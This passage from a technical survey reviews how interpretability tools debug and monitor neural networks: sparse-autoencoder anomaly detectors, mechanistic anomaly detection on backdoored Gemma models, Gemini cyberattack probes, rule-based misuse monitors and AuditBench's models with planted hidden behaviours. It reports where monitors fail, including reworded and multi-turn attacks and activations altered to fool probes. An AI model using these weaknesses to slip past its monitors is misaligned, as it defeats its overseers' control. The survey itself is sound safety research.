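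Their monitor, SAID, uses TopK SAEs trained on several layers of an image classifier. For each class and layer, it stores the average strength of every latent over the training images. When a new image arrives, it takes the averages for the predicted class and calculates:

S = average over layers of cos(z, μ)

Here z is the new image's list of latent strengths at a layer, μ is the stored average, and cos is cosine similarity. The monitor raises an alarm when S is low. The table shows results for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts when its limit is set to accept 95% of ordinary images.

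| Unfamiliar images | SAID AUROC | SAID missed | KNN AUROC | KNN missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.986 | 3.5% | 0.947 | 11.0% |
| Textures | 0.953 | 20.2% | 0.909 | 33.9% |
| NINCO | 0.873 | 47.8% | 0.817 | 55.7% |
| SSB-Hard | 0.726 | 83.8% | 0.649 | 87.3% |
| Average of all eight sets | 0.924 | 26.4% | 0.874 | 37.1% |

Both methods easily detect digits among photographs but miss most of the images in the hardest set. SAID had a smaller advantage on ResNet-50, an older kind of classifier. Its average AUROC there was 0.896, compared with 0.893 for an earlier method called VIM, which missed slightly fewer images.

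Detection depends on the layer as well as the method. Textures and corrupted images stood out most in the earlier layers, while NINCO stood out most in the last one. Adding intermediate layers improved SAID on every dataset. It also improved KNN, with both raw activations and SAE latents, so the SAEs account for only part of SAID's performance.

The latents add a description to an alarm. Karmacharya and colleagues had a vision-language model name each latent from the 25 training images that activated it most strongly, then judge whether the most active latents' names fitted a new image. The names fitted ordinary images better than unfamiliar ones, especially in later layers. A person who receives an alarm can therefore see which concepts the classifier has apparently mistaken the image for. The researchers warn that a mismatch in a late layer may have started earlier. The lists of concepts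 are also long, because the SAEs for the vision transformer use 128 or 384 latents for every image. The study covers only image classifiers, so it doesn't show whether the method would work for language models.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A network can process an input in an unusual way even when the input looks ordinary and the answer is right. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag these cases by detecting when the mechanism differs from those behind trusted examples, without requiring anyone to understand the unusual mechanism.

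Researchers usually test such detectors on models with backdoors, because they know which inputs set off the hidden behaviour. Many detectors look for unusual activations, and a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance from the average activation, which adjusts for how much normal activations vary in each direction. A difference of 5 from the average adds little to this distance in a direction where normal activations vary by 10, but a lot where they vary by 0.1.

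Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the network's losses instead of its activations. They make many copies of the network with slightly altered weights and record how the loss on each example changes from copy to copy. If two examples depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together.

Suppose four copies give a trusted example losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1. If they give a new example losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2, the two sets of losses follow the same pattern and their correlation is 1. If the new losses are instead 2.15, 2.05, 1.95 and 1.85, the correlation is 0. The detector flags a new example that has a low correlation with the trusted set as a whole. Since nobody knows the right answer for the new example, the loss measures how far each copy's output is from the original network's answer.

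Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared this correlation method with four activation-based detectors on backdoored versions of the language model Gemma 2-2B. In one model, a fixed tag in the prompt triggered the hidden behaviour, and the activation-based detectors had AUROCs of 0.943–0.972 after full training. In another, the trigger was any prompt that described the user as a software engineer, and the same detectors scored only 0.454–0.761, perhaps because there was no single unusual word to produce an unusual activation. The correlation method scored 1.000 on the first model and 0.982 on the second.

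This method is slower than checking activations because it runs every input through many altered copies and needs gradients to produce them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster activation monitor first and applying this method only to the runs it flags. The trusted set must contain only examples where both the network's reasoning and its answers were normal, which may be hard to establish. Relying on activations alone is risky because someone can alter a model's activations so that an activation monitor misses the behaviour it is meant to detect.

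Correlation scores can help sort alarms, although they don't identify the unusual mechanism. In a model with two backdoors, grouping examples by their correlations separated the two hidden behaviours from each other and from ordinary answers. An investigator could then examine one example from each group.

### Production probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. A probe uses activations the model has already computed, so running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to read the prompt.

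The simplest design takes the activation h at each token, calculates its dot product with a learned direction w, and averages the results:

score = average over tokens of w·h

Averaging works badly for long prompts. Suppose 10 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt form a harmful request and score 5 each, while the rest score −0.1. The average is about −0.05, which looks harmless. One alternative is to average over each run of 10 neighbouring tokens and take the highest result, which is 5 here. Kramár and colleagues chose a version of this design, which they call a rolling-means probe. It first processes the activations with a small neural network, and it learns how much weight to give each token. Another of their designs, MultiMax, takes the highest-scoring single tokens.

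The table compares each detector's false alarms on ordinary prompts with the attacks it missed. The long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, and the probes shown were trained only on short prompts.

| Detector | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
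| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| Rolling-means probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The linear probe misses nearly every long attack. MultiMax catches almost all of them but raises more false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has far more tokens that could score highly. A larger version of MultiMax flagged 82.14% of the long ordinary prompts. The rolling-means probe is a compromise between the two. Kramár and colleagues estimate that training on long prompts directly would have cost 22 times as much.

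The rolling-means probe did worse on other kinds of input. It missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42.46% of attacks reworded to avoid detection. It also flagged 6.71% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, which are a good test of whether a probe has learned to recognise harmful requests or only their subject.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. The probe classifies prompts with very low or very high scores, and the language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the uncertainty was large. The error measure counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare in real traffic.

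### Rules over named concepts

A probe for cyberattacks gives one score and no reason for it. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, instead detect 23 smaller concepts and combine them with rules that a person can read. The concepts, which they call cognitive elements, include "threaten", "taxation", "build trust" and "payment tools". One rule for scams in which a caller pretends to be from the tax authority is:

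alarm if "threaten" AND "taxation"

To train the detector, the researchers collect short texts that illustrate each concept. They ask the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the concept, and record the outputs of its attention heads across several layers. A small neural network trained on these recordings gives each new token a probability for every concept. A rule raises an alarm if the conversation has contained the combination of concepts it specifies. Changing a rule doesn't require retraining as long as the concepts stay the same.

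Rozenfeld and colleagues tested rules for detecting nine kinds of misuse on the language model Mistral-7B. The rules' average false-alarm rate rounded to zero, even on harmless conversations about similar subjects, compared with 7% for a classifier trained on activations from whole categories of misuse. When a rule raises an alarm, a reviewer can see which concepts triggered it and at which tokens, and can reasonably start debugging there.

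The false-alarm rate varied more on conversations from other sources: it was 0.8% on the DialogueSum dataset and 8.8% on UltraChat. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the original test conversations, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble other text. The rules could also contribute, because they usually cover the whole conversation. A question about tax at the start and a threat in a short story at the end would together satisfy the rule above, although neither is related to a scam.

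### SAE latents and plain probes

GAVEL's developers chose their concepts and collected examples of each. An SAE finds candidate concepts without labels, so a probe on its latents might be easier to interpret or need fewer examples. The latents can't add information, though, because the encoder computes them from the same activation. In the GPT-2 failure audit, for example, the top latents predicted failures no better than the original activations did.

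An SAE would be most useful if its latents made it easier to learn to detect a rare hazard. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested plain and SAE probes for spam and dishonest answers, trained on as few as one positive example. Their SAE probes used the 1,024 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples.

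They chose this number because Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who tested SAE probes on more than 100 datasets, found that performance kept improving until a probe used about 512 latents. A decision that depends on hundreds of latents is hard to check, which weakens the case for SAE probes as a readable alternative. For the spam task on Gemma-2-9b, Tyagi and Heimersheim got worse results from an SAE with about 262,000 latents than from one with about 16,000, though the larger SAE was also sparser.

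Adding ordinary (negative) examples gave a clearer improvement. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on every available negative example instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the five best probes in the test by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain was close to zero. Having a language model write more positive examples also helped, and doubling their number this way worked about as well as doubling the number of real ones.

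These gains did not carry over reliably to new data. When the spam probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, the additional negative examples raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. Spam is also a much simpler concept than the hazards that matter most.

### What the activations add

A probe's success doesn't prove that it found something hidden inside the model, because the same information may be available from the text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a monitor that predicts whether a user's hint changed a model's answer. One version of the monitor used the activations the model produced during the original conversation. Others used activations the same model produced when given an altered copy, such as one with the whole conversation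 pasted into a single message.

Across four models, AUROCs were 0.96–0.98 with the original processing and 0.95–0.97 with the conversation pasted into one message. In all the experiments, the original processing had an advantage of at most 0.014 over the best altered version. Most of the information needed for monitoring was therefore available to a model that only read the transcript afterwards.

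The original processing gave the monitor only a small advantage on average, but a larger one on prompts where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. Activations may therefore be most useful where the text is a poor guide to what the model did. An engineer choosing between an activation monitor and a text-based one should test such cases separately, since they are too rare to have much effect on an overall AUROC.

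### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 contains a fault, and a monitor detects 99% of faults but flags 1% of normal runs. A million runs contain 100 faulty runs and 999,900 normal ones. The monitor flags 99 of the faulty runs and 9,999 of the normal ones, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

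In general, if p is the share of runs with a fault, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = d·p / [d·p + f·(1 − p)]

The table shows how the result for a million runs changes with d and f.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
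| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 49.7% |

Reducing false alarms affects this share far more than detecting the last 1% of faults, which barely changes it. The published false-alarm rates are mostly too high for faults this rare. At the setting used to compare SAID with KNN, each method would flag 5% of normal runs, or about 50,000 in a million. Over the same number of runs, GAVEL would produce about 88,000 false alarms at its UltraChat rate and about 8,000 at its DialogueSum rate. The rolling-means probe would produce about 7,000 at its rate on short ordinary prompts.

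Whether thousands of false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. If an alarm triggers a second automatic check, they may matter little. If a person has to read every alarm, that person will soon stop paying attention. A readable explanation such as GAVEL's then helps mainly by reducing the time spent on each alarm.

If a second monitor with the same error rates checked the 10,098 flagged runs, and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, it would flag about 98 of the real faults and about 100 of the false alarms again. Roughly half of the remaining alarms would then be real. The second check removes far fewer false alarms if both monitors make the same mistakes. This is a realistic concern when a probe is combined with a language model, because harmless questions about cybersecurity caused many false alarms for both. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.09% of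 the short questions of this kind, about twice the rolling-means probe's rate.

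## Why the two purposes call for different partitions

Someone debugging a network starts from a known failure and looks for its cause, while someone monitoring it watches a stream of runs without knowing which are faulty. They need different things from a partition of the network's activations, though both could use the same one.

| | Debugging | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled failures | Available, usually with similar runs that succeeded | Often none for the fault that matters |
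| Units | Changing a unit must change the failure | A unit must respond in the same way to similar normal runs |
| Coverage | The failing runs and those compared with them | Every run |
| Cost | Hours of work on one failure may be acceptable | A small addition to the cost of each run |
| False positives | Each costs another experiment | Each costs a review, and normal runs vastly outnumber faulty ones |

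A unit can predict a failure without causing it. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit of GPT-2 small, the top latent predicted failures well, but ablating it did not improve accuracy. Such a latent could be useful for monitoring if it kept predicting failures on new prompts, but not for debugging.

A latent can also be useful for debugging but work poorly as an alarm. Adding OpenAI's "provocative" latent to a model increased two kinds of bad answer, which makes it a good lead for debugging. But the latent is also active on heated political writing, so an alarm based on it would probably flag a lot of harmless text. This is inferred from the passages that activate the latent, not from a measured false-alarm rate.

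The difference in resources is easier to establish. Latent attribution requires pairs of good and bad answers and a gradient for every completion, which is reasonable for a few hundred failures. The probes for Gemini have to check every prompt, and each check takes far less compute than having a language model read the prompt.

### A constructed example

Suppose an engineer has records of 10,000 normal runs and 100 faulty ones, and sorts their activations into 10 coarse cells. All the faulty runs fall in one cell, along with 900 normal runs. A monitor that raises an alarm when a run enters a cell no recorded normal run has visited will miss every faulty run, because normal runs have visited all 10 cells. The engineer can narrow the search to the cell containing the faulty runs, but nine in ten of the runs in that cell were normal, so whatever they all have in common is not enough to cause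 the failure.

The engineer then divides the same activations into 1,000 fine cells. Now 95 of the faulty runs fall in a single cell that contains no normal runs, and the other five fall in cells that also contain normal runs. But 300 of the next 10,000 normal runs also fall in cells with no recorded normal runs.

| | 10 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs in cells without recorded normal runs | 0 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
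| New normal runs in such cells | 0 of 10,000 | 300 of 10,000 |

The debugger already knows which runs failed, so the 300 normal runs add no work. They can look for what the 95 faulty runs share and test it by ablation. The operator, however, has to examine every alarm, and if one run in 10,000 is faulty, there will be more than 300 false alarms for each real one.

These false alarms occur because the record is too short to fill the rarer cells. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, gives their approximate rate:

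chance of entering an unvisited cell ≈ cells with exactly one recorded run / number of recorded runs

If 300 cells each contain exactly one of the 10,000 recorded runs, the estimated false-alarm rate is 3%. The operator can calculate this before using the monitor, without any examples of faults.

Adding cells eventually stops helping the debugger too. If every run had its own cell, the 100 faulty runs would appear to have nothing in common.

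A coarse description can also be better for monitoring. Geissler and colleagues needed only two quantile markers to detect memory faults in an object detector, but a debugger would need more detail to find the values responsible.

### Refining a partition

One partition refines another if each of its cells lies entirely inside one of the other's cells. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, uses this idea to work out what an observer can and cannot detect. The basic result follows from the definitions. Let c(h) be the cell that contains activation h, and let g be any calculation that uses only the cell:

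if c(h₁) = c(h₂), then g(c(h₁)) = g(c(h₂))

In the coarse version of the example, no threshold or classifier that reads only the cell can separate the 100 faulty runs from the 900 normal ones, even with more training data. A monitor that reads the sequence of cells over several tokens might separate them, because sequences divide runs more finely than single cells do.

The same result limits what an engineer can conclude from finding no difference. As Mahran points out, if a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the network must represent them differently. But the network may also represent them differently when the readings are the same, so a failing run and a passing run in the same cell may still differ in the way that caused the failure.

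An engineer can always merge the regions of a refinement to recover the coarser partition, but can't recover the refinement from the coarser partition. However, a partition with more regions isn't necessarily a refinement. Exemplar Partitioning chooses new exemplars whenever the threshold changes, so a small region in one dictionary can cross the boundary between two large regions in another. Each dictionary may then separate some activations that are grouped together in the other.

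Overlaying two partitions separates every pair of activations that either one separates. Mahran proves that adding a monitor to a group lets the group distinguish more only if the new monitor separates a pair that all the others merge. For example, Exemplar Partitioning ignores the length of an activation, so a separate check on length would distinguish activations that it merges. The proof doesn't cover false alarms, which could arise because overlaying two partitions of 10 cells each can create 100 combinations, and normal runs may not have visited all of them.

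### Box monitors with adjustable resolution

In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) built monitors whose resolution an engineer can adjust. For each class, they collect activations from the training images that the classifier correctly assigned to it and, separately, from those it wrongly assigned to it. They group each collection with k-means and store a box for each cluster, made up of the lowest and highest value of every neuron.

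When the classifier assigns a new image to a class, the monitor checks that class's boxes. It accepts the image if the activation lies only in a box for correct behaviour, and reports uncertainty if the activation also lies in a box for incorrect behaviour. It rejects all other images.

Their worked example uses two neurons. The four activations from correctly classified inputs are (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). The two from misclassified inputs are (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the four correct activations also contains both incorrect ones. If each pair of neighbouring correct activations has its own box, the incorrect ones fall in the gap between them. This changes the verdicts on new activations:

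| New activation | One box for correct behaviour | Two boxes for correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| (0.14, 0.13) | Accept | Accept |
| (0.35, 0.35) | Uncertain | Reject |
| (0.58, 0.56) | Accept | Reject |

Wu and colleagues measure how much empty space the smaller boxes remove by dividing the large box into a grid and counting the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In another of their examples, two small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, a coverage of 28%.

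Frequent uncertain verdicts can mean the boxes are too coarse, or that the network produces similar activations for images it gets right and images it gets wrong. Shrinking the boxes can help tell these explanations apart. But if each box shrinks to a single activation, the overlap will disappear whichever explanation is true.

The researchers tested 480 monitors on a classifier of handwritten digits, using 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. With large boxes, the monitors rarely flagged a digit but missed many of the clothes. With smaller boxes, they generally flagged more clothes, and in most cases they began to flag more digits only at the finest settings. The best setting varied between classes. The results show the same trade-off as the constructed example, although clothes are much easier to distinguish from digits than most real faults are from normal runs.

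Building the incorrect boxes requires enough examples of incorrect behaviour. The digit classifier was right on 99.76% of its 60,000 training images, which leaves about 144 errors, or 14 per class. The "reject" verdict also covers both activations that resemble a recorded error and activations that resemble nothing in the records. Separating them would help a debugger, because only the first kind can be compared with similar earlier failures.

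### One set of concepts for debugging and run-time checks

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* by Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) uses the same named concepts for both purposes. It covers a ResNet18 image classifier with ten classes, such as trucks, ships and frogs, and 18 concepts, such as "wheels", "wings" and "metallic".

The researchers took the meanings of these concepts from CLIP, a vision-language model that gives an image and a suitable caption similar vectors. They fitted a linear map from ResNet18's activations to CLIP's, then checked which concept in each pair the mapped activation resembled more. The results, such as "wheels more than wings", form a grid of 324 yes-or-no values for each image.

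ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of these correctly from the images themselves. Hu and colleagues then gave CLIP's classifier the mapped ResNet18 activations for those 145 images. The classifier chose the wrong class for 61 of them, so they attributed those errors to ResNet18's encoder, the layers that produce the activation. It chose the right class for the other 84, so they attributed those errors to ResNet18's head, the final layer that turns the activation into a class.

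They checked this method by damaging the network on purpose:

| Damaged part | Errors attributed to the encoder | Errors attributed to the head |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, all convolutional layers | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method usually identified the correct half of the network when the damage was widespread, but it mostly attributed the errors to the head when only one block of the encoder was faulty. The concepts also provided a useful lead on what had gone wrong, although it comes from only eight images. For trucks with encoder errors, many of the largest differences from correctly classified trucks involved wheels or text.

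For debugging, the researchers compared images with the same true class. The true class is unknown in operation, so for monitoring they grouped their records by the class the network chose. The monitor flagged a new image if its grid was more like those from earlier faulty runs than those from earlier correct runs. It caught 63–74% of images altered to fool the network in four of five tests and flagged 5–21% of unaltered images. In the fifth test it caught only 9.7%, but those alterations rarely changed the network's answer.

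The results for ordinary misclassifications are hard to interpret. The paper's introduction reports a detection accuracy of about 80%, but its results say the method caught 16.3% of misclassifications overall and flagged 4.9% of correct classifications. The detection rates for individual classes range from 50% to 100%, which is inconsistent with an overall rate of 16.3%. The test also included only about 41 misclassified images, or four per class. If the overall figures are right, about one in ten flagged images would be misclassified, given the classifier's error rate of 3.27%.

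Regrouping the records may also change which errors are easiest to see. If the encoder makes a ship look like a frog and the network classifies it as a frog, the activation is unusual for a ship, so the error stands out in debugging, but the activation may look ordinary among the frogs. If the encoder represents the ship correctly and the head classifies it as a dog, the activation looks normal for a ship but out of place among the dogs. The debugging results for trucks fit this pattern, since encoder errors changed the grid by 0.115 on average and head errors by 0.077. Hu and colleagues did not report run-time detection separately for the two kinds of error, so the run-time half of the argument is an inference.

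### Discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have lost many comparisons with simpler methods. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that these comparisons involve acting on concepts already named, while SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown ones. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the original activations.

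In a more successful study, researchers looked for concepts in news headlines that predict engagement. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, including asking a language model for hypotheses directly.

Peng and colleagues explain the difference partly by how an unreliable latent affects each purpose. Suppose a latent for protests is inactive on half the headlines about protests. A researcher who discovers the concept through this latent can then label the headlines directly and test a hypothesis about the concept without using the latent again. But a detector that depends on the latent will keep missing half the headlines about protests.

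Debugging resembles discovery, because the cause is unknown and an experiment can check each candidate. Hazard detection acts on a known concept, so a probe trained on examples is usually the better choice. This comparison is an inference from their argument. Normal-behaviour monitors fit neither case neatly, because they look for unknown faults but no later step would recover one they miss.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge two objections. Some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, in which case an advantage in discovery matters less. Others think the distinction is too sharp, because better ways of selecting latents may also make SAEs competitive for steering. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) accepts the distinction but notes that discovered features still have problems such as absorption and redundancy.

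Two experiments challenge the claim about discovery more directly. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) stored 26 million activations from Gemma-2-9b with the text around each one. They gave a language-model agent a new activation and let it search for similar ones. The agent named a theme the results shared, averaged some of them to get a direction, removed that direction from the new activation and searched again. It covered 1.9 times as much of the main content of test passages as an SAE did. In detecting ten known concepts, it reached an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.704 for the SAE.

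The comparison has some limits. The original store contained few legal documents, so Balasubramanian and Feizi added some for a test on summaries of bills. They present being able to add documents as an advantage of their method, since an SAE would need retraining. The discovery test also averaged each passage's activations into one vector, which may have put the SAE at a disadvantage because SAEs are trained on the activations of single tokens.

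Discovery with this method requires an agent session for every activation, which would be too slow for checking all runs but is reasonable for investigating a failure. Detection needs less computation because the agent builds a direction for the concept once, and scoring a token then takes a single dot product. An engineer could therefore use the agent to investigate a fault and give the monitor only the resulting direction.

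*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested discovery on 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent guessed right at least once in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had another model write many passages for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

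This is evidence against SAEs as a practical tool for discovery, but the agent may have contributed to the result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to use good evidence that a tool gave them. The SAE tool also showed latents from 50 generic prompts, which may not have triggered behaviours that appear only in particular situations.

### The case for one shared partition

If a monitor and a debugger use the same units, an engineer can trace each alarm to a named unit, look up earlier runs that activated it, and ablate it. GAVEL already provides part of this by listing the concepts involved in each alarm and the tokens where they appeared.

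In the constructed example, sharing the 1,000 cells could also reduce the operator's work. Suppose the 300 new normal runs fall in 60 of the previously unvisited cells. The operator could review one run from each cell and mark that cell harmless, which takes 60 reviews instead of 300. The risk is that a later fault will land in a cell the operator has already cleared.

Once the debugger has found the cell with 95 faulty runs, the operator can prioritize alarms from that cell. But even if none of the 20,000 normal runs so far has entered the cell, the true rate at which normal runs enter it could be as high as about 1.5 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If one run in 10,000 is faulty, false alarms from the cell could then outnumber real ones.

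*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) offers some evidence that one dictionary could support both purposes. Leaving all images of tench out of an SAE's training had little effect on how well it represented the full set of concepts, including tench. This result is an average over all the concepts, so it could hide a larger drop for tench. The paper also suggests that a concept the SAE represents unusually badly may be new, which could help with both anomaly detection and discovery. But if an SAE represents unfamiliar concepts almost as well as familiar ones, this method will miss many of them.

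These benefits are still mostly inferred. Hu and colleagues used one set of concepts for both purposes but did not compare it with units chosen separately for each. Sharing units also has a drawback that follows from the definition of a partition. If a faulty run and a normal run look identical in the shared units, neither the monitor nor the debugger can find the difference in those units. A second alarm that needs little compute and is based on something the shared units don't capture, such as the length of the activation, could catch some of these faults, but the debugger would still have to look beyond the shared units for the cause.

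## Testing partitions against a known answer

A debugger and a monitor both depend on units that correspond to something the network really uses. In a natural network nobody can check this directly, because nobody has a full list of its features or circuits. Researchers therefore also test their methods on cases where someone put the answer there. They have four ways of doing this:

- They generate synthetic activations by adding up feature directions of their own choosing.
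- They compile or train a network to contain a chosen circuit.
- They train a network on a task with a known state, such as a board game.
- They plant a secret, a behaviour or a fault in a network.

These tests differ in how much the researchers know. They know every feature in a synthetic activation. When they train a network to store a secret, they know the secret but not how the network represents it.

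### Generating synthetic activations

Korznikov and colleagues built each synthetic activation x from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions:

x = b₁·c₁·f₁ + b₂·c₂·f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀·c₃₂₀₀·f₃₂₀₀

Each f is a random vector of length 1. The switch b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and c is a random strength, usually close to 1.

In one version of the test, each feature appears in one out of 160 activations. In the other, which is more like real data, the most common features appear in about one out of 16 activations and the rarest in about one out of 300,000. In both versions, an activation contains 20 features on average.

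Earlier synthetic tests typically had about two features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 because SAEs for language models often have at least that many latents per dimension. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, matching the true values in the synthetic data. Someone training an SAE on a real network would have to guess both numbers.

### Scoring a match

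The simplest score takes each true feature and finds the latent whose decoder direction d is most similar to it:

recovery of fᵢ = highest value of cos(fᵢ, dⱼ) over all latents j

Even unrelated latents score above 0 on this measure. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one nearest to any given feature would have a cosine similarity of about a third.

One-to-one matching lets each latent count for only one feature. An algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, and the score, called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is the average similarity over the pairs. MCC ignores whether the similarity is positive or negative.

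Both of these scores look only at directions. The F1 score instead treats each latent as a detector for its most similar feature and compares when the two are active:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the latent's activations where the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects.

Suppose two features, f and g, are at right angles. Each is present on 10% of inputs, and they never occur together. The table gives scores for three possible SAEs with two latents each.

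| The SAE's latents | Nearest cosine | One-to-one | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One along f and one along g, both always right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One halfway between f and g, active for both, and one unrelated latent that is never active | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| One along f and one along g, each missing half of its cases | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The nearest-cosine score counts the halfway latent twice, once for each feature. Neither direction score detects the gaps in the last SAE. Feature absorption causes gaps like these.

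### Good reconstruction with poor recovery

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8.

When the features had unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Matryoshka found a few more moderately common features but missed some of the most common.

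An SAE can reconstruct activations so well while finding so few features because some features appear far more often than others. In this test, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature appearances, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE that ignores the rest loses little reconstruction accuracy, but it is less useful for debugging an unusual failure, which may well involve a rare feature.

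Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK did better because its limit applies to each activation separately, which leaves fewer alternative ways to reconstruct the data during training. This result alone doesn't justify choosing TopK for a language model, where massive activations make TopK's most important latents especially unstable.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made a larger test, SynthSAEBench, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are present at a time, and some depend on others.

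To correlate the features, they draw a number for each one from a joint bell-shaped distribution in which some of the numbers tend to rise and fall together. A feature is present if its number exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.25 for a feature with a 40% chance of being present and 3.29 for one with a 0.05% chance.

They also arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature lower in a tree can be present only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". At most one child of each parent can be present, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

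The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than the network has features. Even with a perfect one-to-one score, this SAE would therefore cover only a quarter of the features.

Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, with an average F1 that peaked at about 0.88, but they reconstructed activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best, but their latents matched the features badly. These SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better and matched the features worse, so it was exploiting the overlap between features instead of separating them.

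Supervised probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. This shows that the activations contained the information the SAEs failed to isolate. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall but lowered precision, so the best setting depends on whether missed cases or false alarms are more harmful.

Matryoshka did well on SynthSAEBench but badly in the smaller test by Korznikov and colleagues. One likely reason is that its nested dictionaries suit features arranged in trees, which the smaller test lacks. SynthSAEBench's published comparison also leaves out plain TopK, which did best in the smaller test.

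Interference also differs. Suppose every present feature has a strength of 1, and absent features are read with a dot product. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 present features together produce a false reading of around √20 × 0.1, or 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would have readings above 1, twice the number of features present. In 768 dimensions with 34 features present, the typical false reading is only 0.21, and almost no absent feature would have a reading above 1.

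Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. They argue that an SAE that fails when every feature is a direction by construction is unlikely to work on a real network. This assumes that the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other respects, but nobody knows how much interference a language model has. Success on the benchmark would be weaker evidence than failure, because real features may not be single directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to model.

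### Compiling a circuit

Synthetic activations don't come from a network, so they can't test whether a method finds the right circuit. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to steps a transformer can perform.

One such program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". An MLP first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. For the sequence "x a x", the outputs are 1, 0.5 and 0.67. A circuit-finding method should return that MLP, that head and the connections between them.

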